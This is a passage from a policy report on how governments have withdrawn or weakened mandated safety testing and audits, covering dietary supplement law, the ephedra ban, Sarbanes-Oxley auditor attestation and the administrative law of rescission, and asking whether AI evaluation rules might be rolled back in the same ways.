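# Withdrawn Safety Tests: How Regulators Have Reversed or Weakened Mandatory Testing and Audits, and Whether AI Evaluation Rules Could Follow

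## What a mandated test is and how one can be withdrawn

Governments often require firms to show that their products or operations are safe. A drug company must submit trial results before it may sell a medicine, and a large bank must work out whether it could survive a deep recession. Such checks, which include tests, audits and reviews, are called assurance. In each, someone compares a product, system or firm with a stated standard and reports the result to people who rely on it. Mandated assurance is assurance required by a law, rule or binding order.

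A rollback is any official act that repeals, narrows, delays or suspends an existing assurance requirement, or makes it voluntary. Since the 1990s American and European authorities have rolled back checks on dietary supplements, company accounts, chemical plants, cars, banks and cattle, and since 2025 some of the first rules on artificial intelligence have been rolled back too. Whether requirements for AI evaluation (structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do) will follow depends partly on what kind of check the law requires, what kind of legal text contains it, and who may change that text.

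### The main forms of assurance

Premarket review requires a firm to satisfy a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, as with new prescription drugs. Periodic inspection checks a product or facility at intervals for as long as it is in use, as when health inspectors visit restaurant kitchens.

In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the firm and the regulator examines the firm or its products. For example, a farm that wants to label its crops organic pays a private certifier to check it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, described such arrangements in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). American agencies also use them for imported food, children's products and medical devices, largely because the number of firms and products to check has grown faster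 than agency budgets.

In self-assessment, the firm examines its own product. The maker of a computer keyboard, for instance, can test it for radio interference and declare the result itself. The Standards Portal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, calls this first-party testing, which a manufacturer, supplier or importer uses as the basis for declaring that the product complies.

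An attestation is a signed statement that a stated condition holds, like the certificate an electrician signs after rewiring a house. It can rest on any of the other forms. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the American standards agency NIST, separate it from testing. A test yields information about a product; an attestation comes later, after someone has decided that the information is good enough. A regulator can therefore demand tests without a signature, or a signature that rests on very little testing. (In European Union law, conformity assessment has a narrower meaning than in the primer's title: it is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale, and depending on the product it may be a self-assessment or may need an outside body.)

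Outside auditors are more independent than a firm's own staff but often know less about its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off at the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Company staff know the system from the inside but work under pressure to meet release dates, and safety teams may have to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders are free of that pressure but often see too little non-public information to judge the risk. They are also not wholly independent if the audited firm pays them. ACUS therefore recommends that agencies consider requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, or requiring firms to change auditors after a set number of assessments. It also lists the cost to small businesses among the factors to weigh before an agency adopts a third-party programme.

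### The standard and the proof

A safety standard and the duty to prove compliance with it are separate requirements, so a government can drop one and keep the other. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand, and a test method determines whether a sample withstands it. If a government makes the test optional, the pipe must still withstand that pressure, and a maker whose pipe fails to do so is still in breach, but nobody has to test it beforehand.

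A rollback can look smaller than it is because officials can withdraw a test and truthfully say that the safety standard has not changed. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal on chemical accidents from the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), would change third-party audits but leave the scope of the General Duty Clause, the Clean Air Act's basic obligation to run such plants safely, unchanged. With this kind of change, the public loses early warning, since the regulator then learns of a breach from its own inspections or from an accident.

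The loss from withdrawing a test may be small because the test may have checked the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps describe a standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass and still be dangerous. Buyers, insurers and courts may also demand proof after the law stops requiring it. How much a test was worth varies by industry and has to be determined from evidence.

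### Forms of rollback

The simplest way to withdraw a test is to repeal the duty, either for everyone, as with vehicle inspections in several American states, or for a whole class of products, as with dietary supplements in 1994. Raising an exemption threshold keeps the duty but exempts more firms or products, based on size or some other measure. Congress released many mid-sized banks from mandatory stress tests this way. A delay postpones the start of the duty, as when Colorado's legislature pushed back its AI Act. Under non-enforcement, the law stays the same but the authority stops pursuing people who break it.

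An authority can also replace an outside auditor with self-assessment by the firm, as happened at American chemical plants. It can make the test voluntary, as the European Union did when it let member states stop testing healthy slaughtered cattle for BSE. A court can also annul the requirement, usually because the body that adopted it lacked the power to do so or skipped a required step.

These forms of withdrawal overlap. An exemption threshold freed small American companies from having an auditor attest to their internal controls, but their managers must still assess those controls, so the exemption also replaced an auditor with self-assessment. A sunset clause ends a requirement on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so they can withdraw a test this way without passing a later act.

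### Who can withdraw what

All of these forms except non-enforcement and annulment change the text of a requirement, so only those with the authority to rewrite that text can use them.

| Where the requirement sits | Who can withdraw it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The president in office | A new order |
| US agency rule | The agency | A proposal, public comment and a reasoned final rule |
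| US agency rule | Congress, under the Congressional Review Act | A simple majority in each house and the president's signature |
| US statute | Congress | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
| EU delegated or implementing act | The European Commission | A new act, which Parliament or the Council (for delegated acts) or a committee of member states (for implementing acts) may be able to block |
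| EU regulation or directive | The European Parliament and the Council | A Commission proposal and the agreement of both |

American states have the same layers on a smaller scale, with a legislature, agencies and a governor. Vehicle inspection requirements and Colorado's AI law are state rules.

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation but cannot repeal a regulation alone. It can change details by itself only where Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have delegated that power. Parliament and the Council can ask the Commission to propose a repeal, but they normally cannot start one without its proposal. National authorities do most of the enforcing, so a rule may go unenforced in one member state but not in its neighbour. The Commission can respond by taking that state to the Court of Justice. The same court can annul EU legislation,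 and the EU treaties require every legal act, including one that loosens a requirement, to state its reasons.

In the United States, the decision not to enforce a rule is mostly the agency's, often under direction from the White House. Such decisions are hard to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce in a particular case.

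### Why orders fall first and statutes last

A president can end an executive order by signing another one, without a vote, a comment period or published evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, describes such orders as flexible and powerful but impermanent, because a later president can generally revoke any that he disagrees with.

An agency's rule takes longer to remove because the agency must repeal it through the same process it used to issue it. Bowers and Sheffner (2021) explain in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* that the Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking to include repeal. The agency must therefore publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and issue a final rule, which generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. For EPA's chemical accident proposal of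 February 2026, the comment period alone ran for 45 days, with a public hearing partway through.

A testing requirement set by statute lasts longest, because repeal needs a majority in both houses, the president's consent and, for most bills, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. But Congress does not have to hold a comment period or explain its decision, and once it has the votes, it can repeal the requirement in a few lines of a much larger bill.

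The ranking has exceptions, and officials have been widening them. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down a rule by simple majority. It did so once before 2017, 16 times in 2017 and three times in 2021 (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*). In 2025 it went further and used the act against rules that were years old.

Agencies may issue a rule without first taking public comment if they have "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives natural disasters and public health emergencies as examples of when waiting might not be appropriate. Hart-Curran and Kranz describe a less dramatic use, in which EPA extended compliance deadlines for methane emissions from existing oil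 and gas sites in July 2025, with immediate effect. Environmental groups sued. In December EPA issued a final version after taking comments, and the court dismissed the case against the first version as moot. In a parallel case about iron and steel plants, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in July 2026 that it could offer no meaningful relief even if EPA had lacked good cause. *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Coghlan, 2025) explains more generally that courts may treat the missing comment period as harmless once a proper final rule has replaced the hasty one.

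This matters most when an agency delays a rule. Bowers and Sheffner report that courts treat suspending a published rule as amending it, and so require the full procedure. In 2018 judges used that reasoning against an EPA delay of chemical accident rules. But if a firm gets six extra months during the litigation, a later ruling cannot take them back. Rules finished in a president's last weeks are even more vulnerable, because a new administration can, without consulting anyone, withdraw any rule not yet published in the Federal Register.

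A president's order may not be enough legal justification for an agency to drop a rule. In April 2025 the Energy Department repealed a regulation on showerheads a week after the president told it to in an executive order. It held no comment period and gave no reason beyond the order. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already complied. Judges have rejected similar reasoning when opponents have challenged it in court. In December 2025 a Massachusetts court held that a presidential directive did not sufficiently explain a halt to wind energy permits.

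### The State Farm test

The leading American decision on rescinding a rule is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned car safety. In the 1960s the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. The department then turned to passive restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. These were airbags and automatic belts that stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. Justice White's opinion counted about 60 rulemaking notices in which officials imposed, amended, dropped and reimposed the passive restraint requirement. The 1977 version covered large cars from model year 1982 and all cars by model year 1984. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

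In 1981, under a new administration and with carmakers in financial trouble, NHTSA rescinded the requirement without claiming that the technology had failed. In 1977 it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99%, mostly of a kind that owners could detach and leave off for good. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that $1 billion was too much to spend on such an uncertain gain. Insurance companies, which pay for crash injuries, challenged the decision in court.

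The Supreme Court rejected the carmakers' argument that judges should review the revocation of a rule as lightly as an agency's failure to make one. Justice White reasoned that revoking a rule reverses the agency's own earlier judgement, so the agency owes more explanation than if it had never acted. A revocation is "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

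All nine justices faulted NHTSA for not discussing an airbag requirement, the obvious response if detachable belts were the problem. They split five to four on the belts themselves. The majority accepted that serious uncertainty can justify revoking a rule, but only if the record supports it and the agency explains its decision, which generally includes saying why it did not look for more evidence first. It found that NHTSA had overlooked inertia, since an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, found the agency's explanation adequate and thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable ground for reassessing costs and benefits.

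Later decisions have made this legal test somewhat easier to meet. As Bowers and Sheffner recount, the Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. It must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute and give good reasons. It must also address any contrary factual findings it made earlier and consider people who have seriously relied on the old policy. For assurance requirements, the earlier findings are the most likely obstacle, because an agency that imposes a test has usually recorded why it is needed. The most tempting way around those findings is still to argue that the evidence is uncertain. EPA's 2026 proposal cites burdens on plants where no specific data show that the current standards have reduced, or would reduce, accidental releases. Under *State Farm* that can be a lawful reason, but EPA would have to support it.

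Winning such a case does not immediately restore the old rule. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA to reconsider. According to a Justice Department brief in later litigation, the new version required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, roughly five years after the 1977 rule would have taken effect. The legal test also applies only to agencies, so Congress can repeal a testing law for a poor reason or for none.

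### Four questions for any rollback

Four questions make it possible to compare rollbacks as different as those of cattle tests and bank stress tests.

- What did the law require, of whom, and in what kind of legal text?
- Who pressed for the change? The firms that pay for a test are an obvious candidate, but regulators short of staff and the wider public have also tired of tests.
- What reasons did they give? Cost, duplication and lack of proven benefit are separate arguments, and each needs its own evidence.
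- What happened afterwards to costs, compliance and harm? This is often the hardest to answer, because the test that a government withdraws may have been the main source of data on the problem it was looking for.

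## Dietary supplements in the United States, 1994

Dietary supplements are vitamins, minerals, herbs, amino acids and similar substances that people swallow, usually as pills or powders, to add to their diet. The *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994* (DSHEA) exempted their ingredients from the food additive rules, which required proof of safety before sale, and left the government to prove that a supplement is dangerous. It is unclear how much protection this removed, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recently lost two court cases over whether those rules covered supplements.

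### Food, additive or drug

Before 1994, the FDA's power over a supplement depended on its legal category. The rules were loosest for food. As Judge Selya explained in *United States v. 29 Cartons* (1993), the law presumes that food is safe, so the FDA can stop its sale only by proving that it is injurious to health. A 1958 amendment reversed this burden for food additives, which are substances that become part of a food or change its characteristics and that experts do not generally recognise as safe. The law presumes an additive unsafe until the FDA issues a regulation on its safe use, and the processor must supply the evidence. Drugs face the strictest review because their makers must show before sale that they are both safe and effective.

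The FDA first tried to regulate high-potency supplements as drugs. *Overview of Federal Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (Hegefeld, 2000) describes 1973 rules that classed most vitamins and minerals as drugs above 150% of the recommended daily allowance. Congress responded in 1976 with the Proxmire Amendment, which barred the FDA from limiting the potency of vitamins and minerals or classing them as drugs because of their potency alone.

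The FDA then turned to the additive rules, arguing that the substance inside a capsule is a food additive, so the seller must prove it safe. In October 1988 it seized 200 bottles of black currant oil capsules on this theory. It suspected that the oil was unhealthy but could not prove it, so the outcome depended on whether the agency or the seller had to do the research. In early 1993 two federal appeals courts ruled against the FDA. Judge Selya called its reading nonsensical because a substance cannot be an additive when there is no other food to add it to. In the parallel case, Judge Cudahy called it an "Alice-in-Wonderland approach" that let the agency shift the burden of proof to processors.

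However, both cases concerned a single active ingredient. Selya's opinion left in place earlier rulings that each active ingredient in a mixture is potentially an additive, and Hegefeld cites a 1992 decision in which another appeals court held that a supplement containing evening primrose oil and vitamin E was an unapproved additive. At the start of 1994, a capsule of one oil was therefore food, but one with two ingredients might need FDA approval.

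Whether DSHEA was a rollback therefore depends on the product. It was one for mixtures, because it removed a duty that Congress had adopted in 1958 and that judges had applied to supplements. For single-ingredient capsules, it mostly confirmed what the courts had just decided, and for some new ingredients it added a notice that sellers of food had never had to file. Even for mixtures, the Act ended a power that the FDA had used only occasionally. The agency had enforced the additive rules by seizing particular products, and many supplements had reached shops without any review.

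The Act also declared a June 1993 FDA notice "null and void" for supplements. The notice was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early request for comments before an agency drafts a rule. According to *The Potent Politics of Vitamins* (Los Angeles Times, 1994), the agency was considering whether to regulate some amino acids and herbs as drugs or additives, and whether to set guidelines for vitamins that are safe at low doses but may be harmful at high ones. The notice did a great deal to provoke the Act, but voiding it was not a rollback, since the FDA had not adopted a rule.

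### The campaign for "health freedom"

The FDA's best evidence of danger was L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took for insomnia and depression. In 1989 doctors linked it to about 1,500 cases of a painful muscle and blood disorder, 38 of them fatal. The case was an imperfect argument for reviewing ingredients before sale, because Time's *Mad About Vitamins* (1993) described the L-tryptophan as contaminated, which suggests a manufacturing fault that a safety review of the ingredient might well have missed. The agency also said that a few other ingredients could cause seizures or liver and kidney damage, though it accepted that most raised few safety concerns.

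FDA commissioner David Kessler gave at least as much weight to false advertising. A 1990 labelling law required "significant scientific agreement" behind health claims, and the FDA had collected examples that fell far short, such as shark cartilage for cancer and raw thymus for AIDS. Kessler told Congress that many adverse reactions went unrecognised and unreported, and that the industry's bill would shift the burden of proving safety to his agency.

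Manufacturers and shops told customers that the FDA wanted to take away their vitamins. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah and Representative Bill Richardson of New Mexico, whose states had many supplement makers and users, had introduced bills in April 1993. To support the bills, the Nutritional Health Alliance, an industry coalition, urged people to write to Congress "or kiss your supplements goodby". In a television advertisement, a SWAT team raided the actor Mel Gibson's house and took his vitamins. Health food shops supplied form letters, and some gave discounts to customers who took part. On a "blackout day", many shops refused to sell products that the FDA was supposedly about to ban.

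Most of the campaign's warnings were exaggerated. Kessler told Time that the FDA had no problem with eight out of ten supplements, and another official told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had no plans to pursue any of the options in its 1993 notice. Some established vitamin companies thought the campaign had gone too far. Critics said it deliberately confused people's ability to buy supplements with what sellers could claim about them, because few customers would have protested for looser advertising rules. But the fears had some basis. Only 18 years earlier, Congress had stopped the FDA from treating high-dose vitamins as drugs. An FDA task force had recommended regulating amino acids as drugs, and agents had raided some clinics and pill makers.

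Two later accounts put the number of letters to Congress at 2.5 million, one in *DSHEA turns 30* by Horn (2024), who worked for the supplement retailer GNC at the time, and the other in the Corporate Counsel Business Journal. Reports from the time give only partial counts and do not confirm that total. Senator Barbara Boxer of California, the most populous state, received 35,000 letters on supplements in 1993, twice as many as on education. A total of 2.5 million would average about 4,700 letters for each of the 535 members, which is plausible for a campaign that ran for more than a year.

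The industry also spent more than $2 million on lobbying, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposed the bill. Hatch owned 1% of a company that distributed vitamin C and iron supplements. He denied any impropriety and said the company dealt mainly in real estate.

In May 1994 a Senate committee approved Hatch's bill by 12 votes to 5, after rejecting a stricter version from its chairman, Edward Kennedy. Hatch then dropped a clause that would have let sellers make health claims more freely, and added emergency powers for the government over dangerous products. Hegefeld reports that the Senate passed the amended bill unanimously in August and that the House passed a further revision by voice vote in October. President Clinton signed it on 25 October, saying that regulators, perhaps with the best intentions, had limited the information people needed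 to make healthy choices. The opponents had won back much of what they wanted on health claims, but the law kept Hatch's provision placing the burden of proof on the government.

Congress gave its reasons in 15 findings at the start of the Act. It found that supplements help prevent chronic disease and so could reduce health spending, that almost half of Americans took them regularly, and that the industry had sales of at least $4 billion a year. On safety, it found that supplements "are safe within a broad range of intake" and that problems are "relatively rare". Unlike an agency under *State Farm*, Congress did not have to back these findings with evidence.

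### What a seller has to do

Under DSHEA, an ingredient is old if it was on the American market before 15 October 1994. A company that wants to sell borage oil, which health food customers were already taking by then, needs no permission and files no evidence of safety. The label must identify the product as a dietary supplement and list the ingredients with their quantities, though a proprietary blend needs only a total quantity. If the label describes an effect on the body, the company must have evidence that the statement is true, print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated it, and notify the FDA within 30 days after sales begin. The label may not claim that the product treats or prevents a disease. The Act contains no list of old ingredients, so the company decides for itself whether borage oil qualifies.

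A company can sell a new ingredient without notifying the FDA if people already eat the substance in food, in a form that has not been chemically altered. Otherwise, it must gather a history of use or other evidence from which it concludes that the ingredient "will reasonably be expected to be safe", and send this to the FDA at least 75 days before shipping the product. The FDA publishes the file, without trade secrets, after 90 days. The agency does not have to approve the ingredient or even reply, and the company may start selling once the 75 days are over. This is much weaker than premarket review because the company itself judges whether the ingredient is safe.

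The FDA's main power applies after a supplement goes on sale. It can act against a supplement that presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people take it as the label recommends, or against a new ingredient with too little safety information. In either case the government bears the burden of proof "on each element". The health secretary may also declare a product an imminent hazard, but cannot delegate that decision and must promptly begin formal proceedings to confirm or withdraw the declaration.

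### Ephedra

Ephedra is a group of plants, known in Chinese medicine as ma huang, that contain stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids. Companies sold it for weight loss, energy and athletic performance. During the 1990s the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths among users. The agency consulted outside advisers in October 1995 and August 1996. In June 1997 it proposed to ban supplements with 8 milligrams or more of these alkaloids per serving, limit the daily dose to less than 24 milligrams, and require a warning not to use the products for more than seven days.

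The proposal relied heavily on adverse-event reports, which doctors and consumers submit voluntarily. These reports are weak evidence of cause, because a man who has a heart attack after taking a pill might have had one anyway, and nobody knows how many users had no trouble. In 1999 GAO agreed that concern was justified but criticised the FDA for basing dose limits on such reports. The FDA withdrew most of the proposal in April 2000.

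The FDA then had to build a better case without help from the companies. The Tenth Circuit noted in *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach* (2006) that the scientific literature on ephedra supplements was thin partly because their makers did not have to submit data. The FDA presented the evidence it eventually gathered in its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004). Ephedrine was well known to act like adrenaline, raising blood pressure and heart rate. A RAND Corporation review found limited evidence of short-term weight loss, along with more frequent palpitations, psychiatric effects and stomach upsets. RAND also found 21 "sentinel events" in the case reports, including strokes, heart attacks and deaths. In these cases, records showed that the person had taken ephedra within the previous 24 hours, and investigators had excluded other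 explanations with reasonable certainty.

GAO found further evidence in the customer call records of Metabolife, one of the largest sellers. It counted 14,684 calls that reported at least one adverse event, 92 of them serious. Among the people with serious events, more than a third of those whose age was recorded were under 30, and most of those whose dose or duration was recorded had stayed within the label's instructions. Their use of the product as directed mattered because the Act's safety standard concerns risk under the recommended conditions of use. The calls had the same weakness as other voluntary reports, but the events they described matched the drug's known effects.

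In February 2004 the FDA banned all ephedra supplements, effective that April. It argued that the risk was "unreasonable" because the chance of heart attack or stroke outweighed a modest, temporary weight loss, and it did not try to show that the risk was "significant". By then it had received more than 48,000 comments, including over 41,000 form letters, most of which opposed further regulation.

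Nutraceutical, a Utah company that had sold ephedra since 1988, sued over products with a daily dose of 10 milligrams or less. In April 2005 a federal judge ruled for the company, holding that the FDA had wrongly required a supplement to show some benefit and had not proved that such low doses were dangerous. The Tenth Circuit reversed her decision in August 2006. It held that the word "unreasonable" calls for weighing risk against benefit, and that the burden of proof had not moved back to the seller because the FDA had done the weighing itself, at its own expense. It found the evidence against even low doses sufficient, citing a record of more than 130,000 pages and about 19,000 adverse-event reports. The U.S. Supreme Court left that ruling in place on 14 May 2007 (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*).

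The ban took effect eight and a half years after the advisers first met, and the main litigation lasted three more years. The earlier law had not kept ephedra off the market either, since Nutraceutical had been selling it for six years when DSHEA passed. Under that law, though, the FDA would probably have had an easier way to remove some of it. Many ephedra pills also contained caffeine, and under the appeals court rulings on mixtures, the agency could have argued that the ephedra in them was an additive whose safety the seller had to prove. The law still treats ordinary food this way, and the FDA noted that ephedrine alkaloids in a conventional food would generally count as an unsafe additive. For ephedra sold as a supplement, DSHEA instead required the government to prove that it was dangerous.

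### Later repairs and measured harm

After ephedra, Congress passed one reform, the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act of 2006. It requires the company named on a label to tell the FDA about serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital stays, within 15 business days of learning of them. A firm in Metabolife's position could no longer withhold such reports. In 2007 the FDA issued the manufacturing rules that DSHEA had authorised 13 years before. These address the kind of failure behind the L-tryptophan deaths by requiring makers to verify the identity of each ingredient and set limits on contaminants, but they do not require makers to show that a pure, correctly labelled ingredient is safe.

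The best estimate of harm comes from a 2015 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the FDA. In a nationally representative sample of 63 emergency departments, they found 3,667 cases between 2004 and 2013 that doctors attributed to supplements. From these they estimated that supplements led to about 23,000 emergency visits a year nationwide (95% confidence interval roughly 18,600 to 27,400) and about 2,150 hospital admissions a year. Weight-loss and energy products caused about 72% of the cases involving palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart.

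A premarket rule could not have prevented all of these visits. About a fifth involved children who took the pills unsupervised, and among people over 65 the most common problem was choking or trouble swallowing. But the method misses slow damage, such as liver injury, that nobody connects with a supplement. The individual risk is low. Even with the 100 million users the Los Angeles Times reported in 1994, 23,000 visits a year is fewer than one for every 4,000 users. The study doesn't show what DSHEA changed, because it has no comparable figures from before 1994.

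A higher number appears in the political debate. According to a press release from Senator Dick Durbin, quoted in National Law Review's *Senator Reintroduces Dietary Supplement Legislation* (2026), the FDA received just over 2,000 adverse-event reports in 2023 and estimates that the true number is above 50,000 a year. That estimate corrects for under-reporting, so it depends on how many events go unreported, and it counts milder events as well as emergencies.

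### The case for the Act

Defenders of DSHEA say it left the FDA with plenty of power. The lawyer Peter Hutt, quoted on the pro-supplement blog The Gormley Files, argued that the agency has more authority over supplements than over ordinary food, including stricter record-keeping rules, and that the changes to court procedure had made no practical difference. The Act did add grounds for action that don't apply to ordinary food. The Tenth Circuit also limited one of the procedural changes. DSHEA tells judges to decide whether a supplement is adulterated without deferring to the FDA, but the court applied this only when the government sues a seller. When a seller challenges an FDA rule, the agency gets the usual deference.

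Hutt's comparison works for food in general but not for added ingredients, which the law treats differently in a cereal bar and a capsule. A stronger defence of DSHEA is that the FDA was slow to use the powers it had. A commission created by the act urged the agency in 1997 to take swift action on products like ephedra, and thousands of people who wrote to the agency about ephedra said it needed no new authority. The FDA's victory in court supports their view of its legal powers. It is weaker evidence that the law works quickly, because the FDA had to produce evidence that a premarket rule would have required from sellers before their first sale.

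The industry also argues that drug-style regulation would be disproportionate. When the American College of Physicians proposed drug-style premarket approval for supplements in July 2026, trade groups rejected it. Stern (2026), in *‘Not prescription drugs’*, quotes a spokesman for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, objecting that vitamins, minerals and probiotics are not prescription drugs. The objection is reasonable for a multivitamin, because full drug trials would cost far more than most such products could earn and the likely harm is small. It is much weaker for new stimulants and weight-loss products, which cause most of the heart-related emergency visits.

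### Reform in 2026

The bills with the most support in Congress would require companies to list their supplements with the FDA, but would not restore a safety test. The FDA has no full list of the supplements on sale because DSHEA does not require registration. Durbin proposed mandatory listing in 2022 and 2024 without success, and reintroduced his bill in January 2026. A House version followed in April. According to National Law Review's *Is Your Product Ready to Be Listed?* (2026), every product would need an FDA listing number, and the FDA would publish labels and ingredients in a searchable database. If the FDA asked, companies would also have five days to name their factories and ingredient suppliers. The Council for Responsible Nutrition and consumer groups support the Senate bill. Established companies can support a register more easily than a premarket test, because a register costs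 them little and exposes less careful competitors.

Another bill would loosen the rules. DSHEA generally bars companies from selling a substance as a supplement if another firm has already begun to study it publicly as a drug. National Law Review's *Dietary Supplement Innovation Act Aims to Address Drug Preclusion Concerns* (2026) describes a House bill, backed by several trade associations, that would lift the automatic bar once drug development has stopped or the main clinical trials have been inactive for seven years.

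Many in the industry had expected a "golden age" of lighter regulation, but Sherman (2026), in *Mid-year 2026*, found more active oversight by both the FDA and the states, though no single event had fundamentally changed the rules. Stern (2026), in *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms*, reported that trade associations began preparing for new legislation, especially on mandatory listing, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Neither listing bill would require a seller to show that an ingredient is safe.

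## Auditors' checks on company internal controls, 2002 to 2026

Since 2004, section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has required larger companies listed in the United States to pay an outside auditor to check the internal procedures behind their accounts. Congress wrote the requirement for nearly every public company, but the smallest never had to comply. Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, have since exempted many newly listed companies and companies with little revenue. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt more than half of the companies that still have to comply, but it had not adopted the proposal by late November.

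Congress changed the rules for supplements in one act, but section 404(b) has narrowed gradually, mostly through exemption thresholds. These thresholds let researchers compare companies just above and just below them. The studies mostly agree that the auditor's check is expensive for small companies, but disagree about whether dropping it did any harm.

### What section 404 requires

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that did not appear on its balance sheet. The telephone company WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after recording ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which inflated its profits. Auditors had approved both companies' accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy.

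Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures a company uses to prevent or catch errors and fraud in its accounts. For example, one employee might approve new suppliers and another pay them, so that no single employee can invent a supplier and collect the payments. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion in the annual report. They may not call the controls effective if they know of a material weakness, a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts unnoticed. Section 404(b) requires the company's auditor to attest to the managers' assessment.

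According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review for Congress, the auditor combines this work with the ordinary audit of the accounts. The auditor must test both the design of the controls and whether they work in practice, including controls that an ordinary audit would not test. For the supplier rule, that might mean checking that the payment software enforces it, then checking who approved each payment in a sample. The auditor judges how serious any failures are and publishes an opinion on the controls as of the end of the year.

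An exempt company must still publish its managers' assessment of its controls and pay for an ordinary audit. During that audit, the auditor must learn how the relevant controls work and tell the managers and the board's audit committee in writing about any material weakness found. But the auditor does not have to test all the important controls, so investors must rely on the managers' assessment of whether the controls are sound.

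### How the exemptions grew

The SEC's first rules, issued in 2003, applied to almost all public companies, though on different dates. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders such as directors or a parent company) of at least $75 million had to comply from 2004. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) recounts that the commission repeatedly put off compliance for smaller companies between 2003 and 2009, on the ground that they might find the reports harder to prepare. Managers of these smaller companies began publishing their own assessments in 2007, but their auditors never had to attest to them.

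The requirement was expensive for larger companies in its early years. GAO cites a study of 2004 to 2007 in which audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company first became subject to it, compared with about 8% at companies already covered. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to supervise auditors, replaced its 2004 standard with a lighter one that dropped procedures the board considered unnecessary. SEC staff later found that compliance costs fell significantly after the change.

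The saving may not have lasted. On Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the accounting professors Jenny McCallen, Roy Schmardebeck and two co-authors described a study in which the extra cost of attestation shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly its early level from 2011, after regulators began in 2010 to press auditors harder on their control tests. One audit committee member told GAO that between 2012 and 2024, the hours auditors spent testing controls at a single company rose from 3,000 to 8,000 and fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. That company may be unusual, since fees in GAO's sample were roughly flat from 2019 to 2023. The PCAOB told GAO that its standard had not changed since 2007 and that it had applied the standard consistently.

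In July 2010 Congress made the exemption for companies below $75 million permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law tightening financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Little changed for these companies, because seven years of postponement had already spared them the audit. The Act exempts every company that is neither a "large accelerated filer" nor an "accelerated filer", without specifying the $75 million figure. The SEC defines these two categories, which it had created to set deadlines for annual and quarterly reports, so it can enlarge the exemption by redefining a category, without a new act of Congress.

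The same law told the SEC to study how to lighten the burden on companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million. In April 2011 its staff recommended keeping the requirement for these companies, because costs had come down and auditors' tests had generally led to the disclosure of weaknesses that managers had not reported.

A year later, Congress also exempted "emerging growth companies" from the auditor's check for up to five years after listing. The exemption was part of the JOBS Act of 2012, which aimed to encourage companies to list on the stock market. Companies qualify if their annual revenue is below a limit, now $1.235 billion, and lose the status early if their float reaches $700 million.

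In 2020 the SEC redefined its accelerated filer categories to exclude companies with revenue below $100 million and a public float below $700 million, which freed them from auditor attestation. Biotechnology companies were the standard example, since investors may value one at hundreds of millions of dollars years before it sells anything. Several had written to the SEC that they would spend the savings on scientists and clinical trials, and one expected to save about $1 million in 2020.

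### What the check costs

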